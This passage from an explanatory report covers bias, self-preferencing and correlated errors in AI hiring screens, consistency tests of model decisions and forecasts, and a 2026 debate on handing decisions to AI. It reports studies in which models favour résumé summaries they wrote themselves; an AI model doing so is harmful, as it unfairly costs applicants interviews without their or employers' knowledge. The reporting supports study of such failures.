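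A model can also treat every group fairly and still choose arbitrarily. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias by name, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it chose. An employer can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders, as the Kickstarter tournament did.

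### Applications written by AI

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, and models tend to prefer their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé and left the rest unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and picked the one it judged stronger.

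A model's self-preference score is the chance that it picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the person's. After an adjustment for writing quality, the five larger models scored 67% to 82%. GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it would choose its own summary in 91 out of 100 pairs of similar quality.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The model chose four of ten résumés for interviews. Five had summaries written by people, and the other five were the same résumés with summaries written by the model itself. The versions with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation. Each pair of résumés described the same candidate, so a fair evaluator would have picked both kinds equally often.

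The effect is probably smaller when a model is given more than a summary and all applicants use AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they were also given the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

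A small advantage from a better writing tool can still keep other candidates from getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues split the 50 candidates for each job into the best 25 and the rest, based on the CV alone, and gave each half letters written by a different model. In the worst combination, the best candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop, and the others used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference in tools pushed 1.8 of the best 25 out of the top half. For comparison, about two of the 25 fell out of the top half even when everyone used the same tool.

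The candidates hadn't applied for these jobs, and no recruiter checked which were better. Still, an applicant who can't afford a good writing tool could lose an interview for that reason, and neither the applicant nor the employer would know.

### A thousand decisions from one model

A fault like this does more damage when one model makes all the decisions. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen n applications, and each decision has a probability p of being wrong. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. The expected number of errors is np whatever r is, but the variance of that number is

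np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The first part, np(1 − p), is the variance when errors are independent. The part in square brackets accounts for the possibility that each of the n errors occurs together with the n − 1 others.

With 1,000 applications and an error rate of 5%, the employer should expect 50 errors. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 7, so nearly every batch of 1,000 has between 30 and 70 errors. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 69. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that when one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 5% to 14.5%.

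A correlation of this size could arise if the model gets 2.7% of decisions wrong in nine batches out of ten, and 25.7% wrong in the tenth because many applicants in that batch trained in a country whose qualifications it misreads. The average is still 50 errors per batch, but most batches have about 27 and the tenth has about 257. An appeals team with time to correct 60 mistakes per batch would have spare capacity most of the time, but would leave nearly 200 applicants in the tenth batch with wrong decisions.

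Average accuracy therefore doesn't tell an employer how a model will perform at scale, and it is harder to measure than it looks. The factor in square brackets is the same one that raised the number of patients needed in the Kenyan trial. Here it is about 101, so 1,000 decisions from one batch are only as useful for estimating the model's overall error rate as about ten independent decisions. An employer who tested the model on an ordinary batch would conclude that it is wrong 2.7% of the time, however many applications from that batch they tested. Testing a few applications from each of many batches would give a more accurate estimate.

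Human recruiters make correlated errors too, because they work from the same guidelines and often share a background. But the 131 recruiters in the Philippine experiment also had their own habits, so some of their errors would have cancelled out. A company that sends 400 questions to OpenAI's Decisions API in one request gets all 400 answers from the same model.

### How a better system can leave employers worse off

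Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without an unusual event, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

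In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy one from a vendor that sells the same ranking to everybody. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Take an invented case with three candidates, two of them equally strong and one weak. The shared system is more accurate than the recruiters. It less often ranks the weak candidate first and more often ranks that candidate last:

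| Position of the weak candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's recruiter | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Shared system | 5% | 50% | 45% |

If both firms use their own recruiters, the firm that goes first hires the weak candidate 20% of the time, and the firm that goes second does so 32% of the time. The second figure is 32% because the first firm takes a strong candidate 80% of the time, and the second firm's recruiter then prefers the weak candidate to the remaining strong one 40% of the time. If both firms use the system, the first firm hires the weak candidate only 5% of the time. But the second firm has to take the second candidate on the same list, who is the weak one half the time.

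Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its overall chance of hiring the weak candidate is the average of the two cases:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 26% | 26% |
| Only A uses the system | 14.5% | 29% |
| Both use the system | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Each firm does better with the system whatever the other firm does, so both buy it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Two recruiters would give the firms separate opinions, and the second opinion would often catch a mistake in the first, but the shared system gives both firms the same opinion.

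Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, a harmful system like this one exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, and it is always more accurate than the recruiters. They didn't prove that every shared system does harm, and a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of the second opinion. In the example, if the system ranked the weak candidate second only 35% of the time and last 60% of the time, both firms could use it and cut their risk to 20%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

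Suppose each of five employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, all five reject the applicant about once in 3,000 cases. If they all use the same system and it gives the same answer each time, all five reject the applicant in one case out of five, and applying to more employers that use it doesn't help.

### How often different models make the same mistake

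Employers could try to avoid this by choosing different models, but that helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on questions that mostly had more wrong answers to choose from, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

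Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose the same ones. A more worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Employers who each pick the best model available may therefore get similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure may be too high, because a mistake in the human rating counts as an error by both models.

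*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors that copies of the same model make on the same questions. By the formula above, ten such copies are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared faults, because a surprising event makes every good forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even two forecasters who always stated the true probability would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure.

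Kim and colleagues simulated how this similarity would affect applicants. Up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

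These percentages don't measure unfairness directly. Twenty perfect recruiters picking the top quarter of applicants for the same job would all reject the same 75%. The harm comes from agreement based on shared mistakes or irrelevant preferences. For example, *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that most of the models it tested marked down résumés that expressed scepticism about AI, so a good accountant who expressed such doubts could be rejected by many firms at once.

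Monoculture helped some applicants in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model. The top applicants received several offers to choose from. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best when they used the latest models from different companies. The latest models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models would, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

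### Shared human biases and easier audits

Defenders of AI screening can reply that human recruiters also share biases. The 1.6-point gap in favour of White names was an average over 108 companies, so many applicants with Black names meet the same prejudice repeatedly, even without shared software. A fair test would compare a model's shared errors with those of recruiters, but the studies of model errors don't include recruiters separately judging the same applications.

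A model is also much easier to test than a person. To measure bias in people, researchers had to send tens of thousands of fake applications and wait for replies. Gao and colleagues showed each model the same candidate under two names and repeated this 24,024 times. Anyone can run such a test before a model rejects any applicants, and run it again after every update.

Faults are also easier to correct, because one change reaches every decision. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, GPT-4o's self-preference score fell from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 79% to 30%. A majority vote with two small models brought GPT-4o's score down to 30%, but replacing the small models with coin tosses would already have halved it to 41%. Coin tosses would also have made the choices less accurate, so an employer should check that a fix doesn't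 lower bias just by adding noise.

Correcting a bias against a group can also go too far and create a bias in its favour. Gao and colleagues think changes in training may explain why newer models favour Black and female candidates, and they regard that as unequal treatment too. If many employers use the same model, they all adopt the new bias when they update.

Central systems also make it easier to hold someone responsible. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A single case can therefore cover decisions at many employers, which would be hard if thousands of separate recruiters had made them.

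But auditors find only the faults they test for. An audit that changes applicants' names wouldn't reveal that a model gives higher scores to letters written by DeepSeek or lower scores to critics of AI. It also can't show whether the people a model rejected would have been good at the job. An employer could learn that only by hiring a few of them at random.

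## Insurance claims and the test of consistent choices

An insurer that receives more suspicious claims than its investigators can handle has to choose which ones to send them. When Helzner studied this kind of triage, he had no record of outcomes and no answer key. An evaluator without either can still check whether a model's choices are consistent with one another.

### A score for sensitivity

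Helzner assumes that a decision-maker has an expected utility for every option and tends to pick the highest, with some mistakes. The probability of choosing option a from a menu is

P(a) = exp(α EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(α EU(b))

where the sum runs over every option b on the menu. This formula is known as softmax. The number α measures how sensitive the choices are to expected utility. At α = 0 every option is equally likely, and as α grows the choices settle on the best option. Utilities run from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. Without a fixed scale, doubling every utility would have the same effect as doubling α.

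With two options, only the gap between them matters:

| α | Better option chosen when the two are worth 0.6 and 0.5 | When they are worth 0.6 and 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 52% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 88% |

Under this model, most mistakes are small because they happen when the options are nearly equal. That makes α more informative than a count of wrong choices, which would treat small and large mistakes alike.

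### Thirty claims and thirty gambles

Helzner tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose which of two to four insurance claims, drawn from a pool of 30, to send to two investigators. The possible outcomes were that both, one or neither would agree that the claim deserved their time. In the second, the model chose among 30 gambles on drawing balls from urns, with prizes from $0 to $3. It knew the mix of balls in only some of the urns.

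The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among the assessments. Separate software turned the assessments into lists of numbers, and α was estimated by a statistical fit to these numbers and the choices. Each condition had about 100 menus. The model saw each menu in three different orders, because order had affected the choices in preliminary runs.

Helzner repeated everything at five temperatures. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's output more random, so α should fall as it rises.

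| | Change in α per unit of temperature (90% interval) | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | 98% |
| Claude, claims | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | 56% |
| Claude, urns | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) | 77% |

The expected pattern appeared in two of the four cells. On the urns, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. For two gambles 0.02 apart in expected utility, this drop lowers the chance of picking the better one from 90% to 74%.

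The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the claims task, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The two models may therefore respond to temperature in the same way.

The experiment shows that the measure can detect added randomness in a model's choices. It doesn't show whether either model triages claims well, and no people did the task for comparison.

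### Beliefs and goals that look alike

The fit estimated α fairly precisely but recovered the models' beliefs and utilities poorly. The reason is that choices depend on the two only in combination. Give a claim 0 if neither investigator agrees and 1 if both do. Here are two ways for a model to value the same claim at 0.5:

| | Chance that one investigator agrees | Chance that both agree | Value of one agreeing | Expected utility |
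|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 50% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the two models' differences cancel out like this on every claim, the models will make the same choices. The insurer would still want to know which model it has, because it could check the model's probabilities against what investigators later decide, while the value of a single agreement is a policy choice.

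The fit can also accommodate strange beliefs, because it describes each of the 30 claims with 32 numbers, which Helzner acknowledges is enough to fit any pattern of beliefs across the claims. Only the fit's starting assumptions constrain those beliefs. A model that always forwarded the claim with the longest description could therefore get a high α. A low α is ambiguous too, because the model may be choosing carelessly or carefully following some other rule. For these reasons, Helzner compares α only within one design and doesn't use it to rank models by rationality.

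### Contradictions without an answer key

A simpler test requires no statistical fitting. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for rules that correct answers must obey, even when nobody knows what the correct answers are. If a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

Their clearest case is chess, where machines have been far better than people for years. Rotating the board makes no difference in a position without pawns or castling. Fluri and colleagues gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions in different orientations. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Evaluations of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, on a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated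 Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. Once Black had made that move, the estimate dropped to zero, an inconsistency that even a beginner could recognise.

The same method works for bail, where nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 real criminal records and made versions that were clearly worse or better, for example by changing a misdemeanour to a felony. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The two decisions in each case can't both be right, whatever the defendant would have done.

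GPT-3.5-turbo is very old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that result would be harder to interpret. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks doesn't make a model trustworthy, because its remaining errors may be ones the checks don't cover.

### A sure loss for the forecaster

We can measure how serious a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it without risk. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the example of a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. At those odds, 60 cents is a fair price for a contract that pays a dollar if the Democrats win, and for the same contract on the Republicans. A trader can sell the model both contracts for $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader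 pays out at most a dollar and keeps at least 20 cents.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows one exactly when no probability distribution fits them all. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to test 15 models on share prices. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a day, they asked 14 questions, in separate sessions, about the range in which the next day's return would fall. A computer then searched for the most profitable set of bets against the answers.

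In one case a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to only 78.33%. If contracts paying $1 were priced at these odds, a trader who bought the contracts on a small fall and a small rise and sold the one covering both would make about 3.3 cents for certain.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar of contracts traded ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but they ranked in nearly the same order on both measures (rank correlation 0.91). Adding a news headline about the company to the question made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent, and adding irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

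Despite the high correlation, Paleka and colleagues found reasons for caution about using consistency in place of accuracy to judge forecasts that won't settle for years. Their check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on one set of questions. The simplest check, whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another. Part of any such correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at everything.

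Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks without knowing anything about the questions. So if a developer trained a model to pass the checks, its results on them might no longer indicate how accurate it is.

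### Tasks with a known best action

Consistency checks can find mistakes, but they can't measure how good the remaining choices are. Laboratory tasks can measure this because the researchers set the odds. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 360 people on three classic psychology tasks, with 120 people on each task.

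In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more at first but lose money in the long run because of occasional large penalties. All five models avoided those decks more often than people did, and four came close to the results of standard algorithms for the problem. Most models also beat people on a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes.

In the third task, the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, guess which colour hides a coin, and stake part of their points. OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. The two highest scorers staked around 90% of their points whatever the odds. People staked about 25% when the boxes were split six to four and raised their stakes as the odds improved.

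Whether the models or the people bet better depends on the goal. With a 60% chance of winning an even bet, staking 90% of one's money raises its expected value by 18% per bet. But someone who kept doing this with their savings would multiply them by 1.9 in about six bets out of ten and by 0.1 in the other four, which over a long run shrinks them by about 41% per bet. Staking 25% would make them grow by about 2% per bet. The bold strategy is therefore best for maximising expected points, but far worse than the cautious one for a person who has to live on the money.

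Broader tests of rationality have a similar problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check!*, combined tests from six fields and found high overall scores, especially for larger models. Some tests have correct answers, such as those that check whether a model ignores base rates. Others are questionnaires in which the model describes itself, including one on how much it enjoys thinking. A model's description of itself is weak evidence of the decisions it would make.

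### Every move in a card game

Games with hidden information are closer to business decisions because the player has to guess what an opponent knows. For small games, a computer can find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) used equilibrium strategies to score every move by three models in five games, including two tiny versions of poker. Scoring moves instead of winnings removes much of the luck from the results.

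After each move, the researchers separately asked the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or position, then checked whether the move was a best response to that belief. Depending on the model, 39% to 53% of moves were best responses, compared with about 36% to 38% expected from random moves. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy adapted to the situation, the model never adapted its play. Part of this rigidity came from running the models at temperature zero, and it became less common at a slightly higher temperature.

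A mismatch between a model's stated belief and its move doesn't prove that the model ignored the belief. The two questions described the opponent differently, and the stated belief may not be the one behind the move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity can be much more accurate than the ones it states. The betting tests have the same problem, because they check only stated probabilities.

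The scores also measure distance from one particular equilibrium, not money lost. A player who notices that an opponent always bets should depart from equilibrium to exploit that habit, but the scoring would penalize that. The three models are small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

Full-size two-player poker is too large to solve exactly, so the *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) measures stronger models by their results against a strong poker program. In *PokerSkill* (2026), models played that program with written expert guidance. GPT-5.5 lost 0.057 big blinds per hand, give or take 0.021, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.080. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The guidance cut the models' losses roughly in half, and they lost less than Slumbot, a program that had won a computer poker championship.

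Little of this carries over to the insurer's decision. Poker has fixed rules and both players want more chips, whereas fraudsters change their methods once a company learns to spot them, and an insurer has to weigh the money it recovers against the honest customers it offends. Nobody can compute the best claim to investigate. But the insurer can still use the consistency checks, by showing a model the same claims in a different order or adding evidence of fraud to one of them.

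### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a model has to choose between two claims, one filed on a Sunday and one on a weekday. It is convinced that Sunday claims are fraudulent 20% of the time and weekday claims 5% of the time, when in fact it is the other way round. Over 100 such pairs:

| Who chooses | α | Frauds found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the false belief | Very high | 5 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 12.5 |
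| Model with the true belief | Very high | 20 |

The false belief does more damage because the model applies it so reliably. Both models would pass any test of consistency. The coin toss would fail badly, but it would find more than twice as many frauds as the mistaken model.

A model can also have accurate beliefs and the wrong goal. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose, without reasoning first, between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models' rankings were almost never circular. Someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would lose money by paying a small fee for each swap until they were back at the option they started with. The models also rejected options that were worse in every respect.

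All 12 were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Two of the example portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's paper have expected returns of 5% and 12%, with standard deviations of 10% and 20%. Each can be scored as its return minus k times the square of its standard deviation, where a higher k means more dislike of risk. A client with k = 0.01 gives the safer portfolio 4 and the riskier one 8, while a model with k = 0.03 gives them 2 and 0. The model will consistently choose the safer portfolio for a client who wants the riskier one. Buchanan and Foster showed that further training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, but somebody first has to find out what the client wants.

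### How much a contradiction proves

Defenders of consistency tests can accept all this and reply that a contradiction still proves an error, even before the outcome is known. It also shows the error's minimum size. When a model gives two rival parties 60% each, at least one forecast is at least 10 points too high, because the true chances can't add up to more than 100%. The trader's guaranteed profit was 20 cents on two one-dollar contracts, or 10 cents per dollar. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit per dollar always matches the minimum error in this way. So Mistral Small 3.2's average of 20 cents per dollar means that, for a typical stock and day, at least one of its 14 answers was off by about 20 percentage points.

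An insurer could calculate a similar minimum error rate for its own decisions. Suppose it shows a model 1,000 pairs of claims, each pair in both orders, and the model changes its choice for 80 pairs. For each of those 80, one of the two answers must be wrong, unless the claims are so evenly matched that either choice would do. If none are that evenly matched, at least 80 of the 2,000 answers, or 4%, are wrong. But such pairs may be common among the 80, since Buchanan and Foster found that the order of the options changed a model's choice only when the model was nearly indifferent between them.

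If the model never changes its choice, the test gives a minimum error rate of zero, but the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The insurer could give its own staff the same test, but that would also give only a minimum. If the staff's minimum were 10% and the model's 4%, the staff would be less consistent, but the model could still be making more mistakes.

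## Whether people should hand decisions over, and whether human approval is a check

Even if an insurer somehow learned that its model chose claims better than its staff, it would still have to decide whether to let the model choose. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger choice, whether people should give decisions to machines far more intelligent than themselves.

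### The dispute of November 2026

The argument began with a report on the news site Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills wrote that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep control. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

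Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

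Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task from beginning to end. He opposes the first and wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. His view of the second, which includes tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, is mixed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more automation is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. But he would slow or stop it where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI builds its own successors without enough human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender'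 free will to AI* (2026) reports that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stands by its report.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. Castro notes that Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's.

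None of these executives argued for letting AI govern, so in practice they disagree about tasks. But tasks are hard to separate from governing. An AI system that decides one claim for disability benefits is completing a task, but if it decides every claim in the country, the patterns in its decisions become the country's benefits policy, even though no parliament voted for them.

### The case for handing decisions over

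Mills summarises the reasoning of Amodei and others. Once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, they think, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to driverless cars. For an everyday decision, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system's decisions lead to better results, on average, than those of the people who would otherwise decide.
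2. The system treats similar cases alike, and people don't.
3. It decides faster and at lower cost.
4. Many decisions now get no careful attention from anyone.
5. Handing the decision over does no other harm large enough to outweigh these gains.

The evidence for the first premise varies widely by task. It is strong for injury crashes involving Waymo's taxis, good for ranking defendants by risk in New York, and thin for running a company. For most of the decisions that companies now delegate, nobody has compared the model with the staff, so those decisions don't meet the condition in the Axios summary that the model be "demonstrably" better.

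People are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company. When two of its underwriters priced the same case, their premiums typically differed by 55% of the average of the two, while executives expected about 10%. At least one of the two premiums must be wrong. But consistency helps only if the first premise also holds, because a system that relies on a false assumption about fraud will apply it to every claim.

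Speed and low cost are easy to establish, but a firm can mistake them for good decisions. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, warns of this in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Adam Mills, 2026). A lender can automate a larger share of its decisions while its business gets worse, because the system approves bad loans. If automation saved $15 of staff time per application and a bad loan cost $10,000, one extra bad loan in every 667 applications would cancel the saving.

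The fourth premise lowers the standard a system has to meet. If the alternative is no decision at all, as for patients who let a prescription lapse, a system somewhat worse than an expert can still do good. But a firm that has a cheap system rarely uses it only for neglected cases. The firm can also save money by giving the system cases that its experts handle carefully, and for those the system has to beat the experts.

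### The case against

The best-known academic criticism of such systems is *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. It covers machine-learning systems whose predictions about a person's future determine how an institution treats them, as in bail, hiring and child welfare. Developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper lists seven recurring flaws and argues that the systems often fail by those standards. It also argues that developers should have to show that a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

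One of the seven flaws is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a defendant is likely to miss court because he has no car, an accurate risk score would support jailing him, though a lift to the courthouse would cost much less. Another is that the data record something other than what the institution cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns such concerns into questions that an organisation can answer in writing before it builds a tool.

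Defenders of handing decisions to machines can reply that people have these flaws too. Judges also rely on arrest records to make predictions, and most don't offer defendants a ride to court. Nobody has shown that the average manager decides well, so demanding proof only from the machine favors whoever decides now. This is a fair answer to a demand for perfection, but the machine still needs to be compared with the people it would replace, and whoever wants to change the system is usually in the best position to run that comparison.

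Contested goals are a harder problem. A defender can argue that writing a goal into software brings it into the open, but this works only if somebody states the goal. If a city tells its bail system to accept one missed court date to avoid ten days in jail, voters can see that choice and object to it. They can't see the different trade-offs that a hundred judges make. A language model told only to "make a fair decision" applies some balance between the two harms that neither the city nor the voters chose.

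#### Who answers for a mistake

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Sunstein and three of the researchers behind the New York bail study, argues that algorithms can make decision-makers easier to hold to account. Investigators can inspect an algorithm's goal and training data, whereas a manager who rejects an applicant can hide a bad motive or be unaware of it.

This is convincing for a formula that predicts missed court dates, but only partly true of a language model. Investigators can rerun a case with one detail changed, as the hiring studies did with names. However, they can't inspect the model's goals directly, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

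Wehmeyer says responsibility for a decision stays with the bank or insurer even when another company supplied the model. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, takes the same view of research. Such a rule determines who is responsible for a mistake, but that person or company may have had no realistic chance of noticing it.

#### The right to contest a decision

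Someone who loses a job or a benefit has an interest in hearing the reasons and making their case to someone who can change the decision. European data protection law, in force since 2018, lets people contest certain important decisions that a machine made alone and ask for a person to intervene.

*Against Predictive Optimization* argues that a proper appeals process uses up the efficiency gains that justified the system. If a model saves an agency ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions a year, it saves 1,667 hours in total. If 10% of people appeal and each appeal takes an hour, appeals take 1,000 of those hours, and a 17% appeal rate would use up all of them.

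A defender would answer that people also appeal human decisions, so only the additional appeals count against the machine. Appeals also reveal mistakes, which the agency can use to correct the system, but these mistakes are a biased sample because people with little time or money tend to accept wrong decisions.

#### Lost skill and handovers that can't be undone

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on research into automation and doesn't measure how fast the loss happens. Even a slow loss could make delegation hard to reverse. A firm that hands over its credit decisions can take them back in the first year, while its loan officers are still there, but ten years later it may have nobody who knows how to make them.

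One remedy would be to have people decide a random tenth of cases without the machine. This would keep staff in practice and provide the comparison group that most firms lack. However, if the machine is better, a tenth of customers would get worse decisions.

Amodei compares his objection to AI government to the old argument that an autocrat who decides efficiently still has no right to rule. On this view, people have a claim to govern themselves, so even proof that an AI system would govern better wouldn't justify letting it. Someone who cares only about results would disagree, but would still have to consider what happens if the proof is wrong and voters can no longer remove the system.

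### The person who approves

The usual compromise is to let the machine do the work and have a person make or approve the final decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind it, which is that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action causes. Each participant worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory programme that some of its members had joined. Participants had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then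 recommend expanding or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

Four choices came up along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms' levels, with statistical adjustment |
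| Farms to cover | Those in the programme | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |

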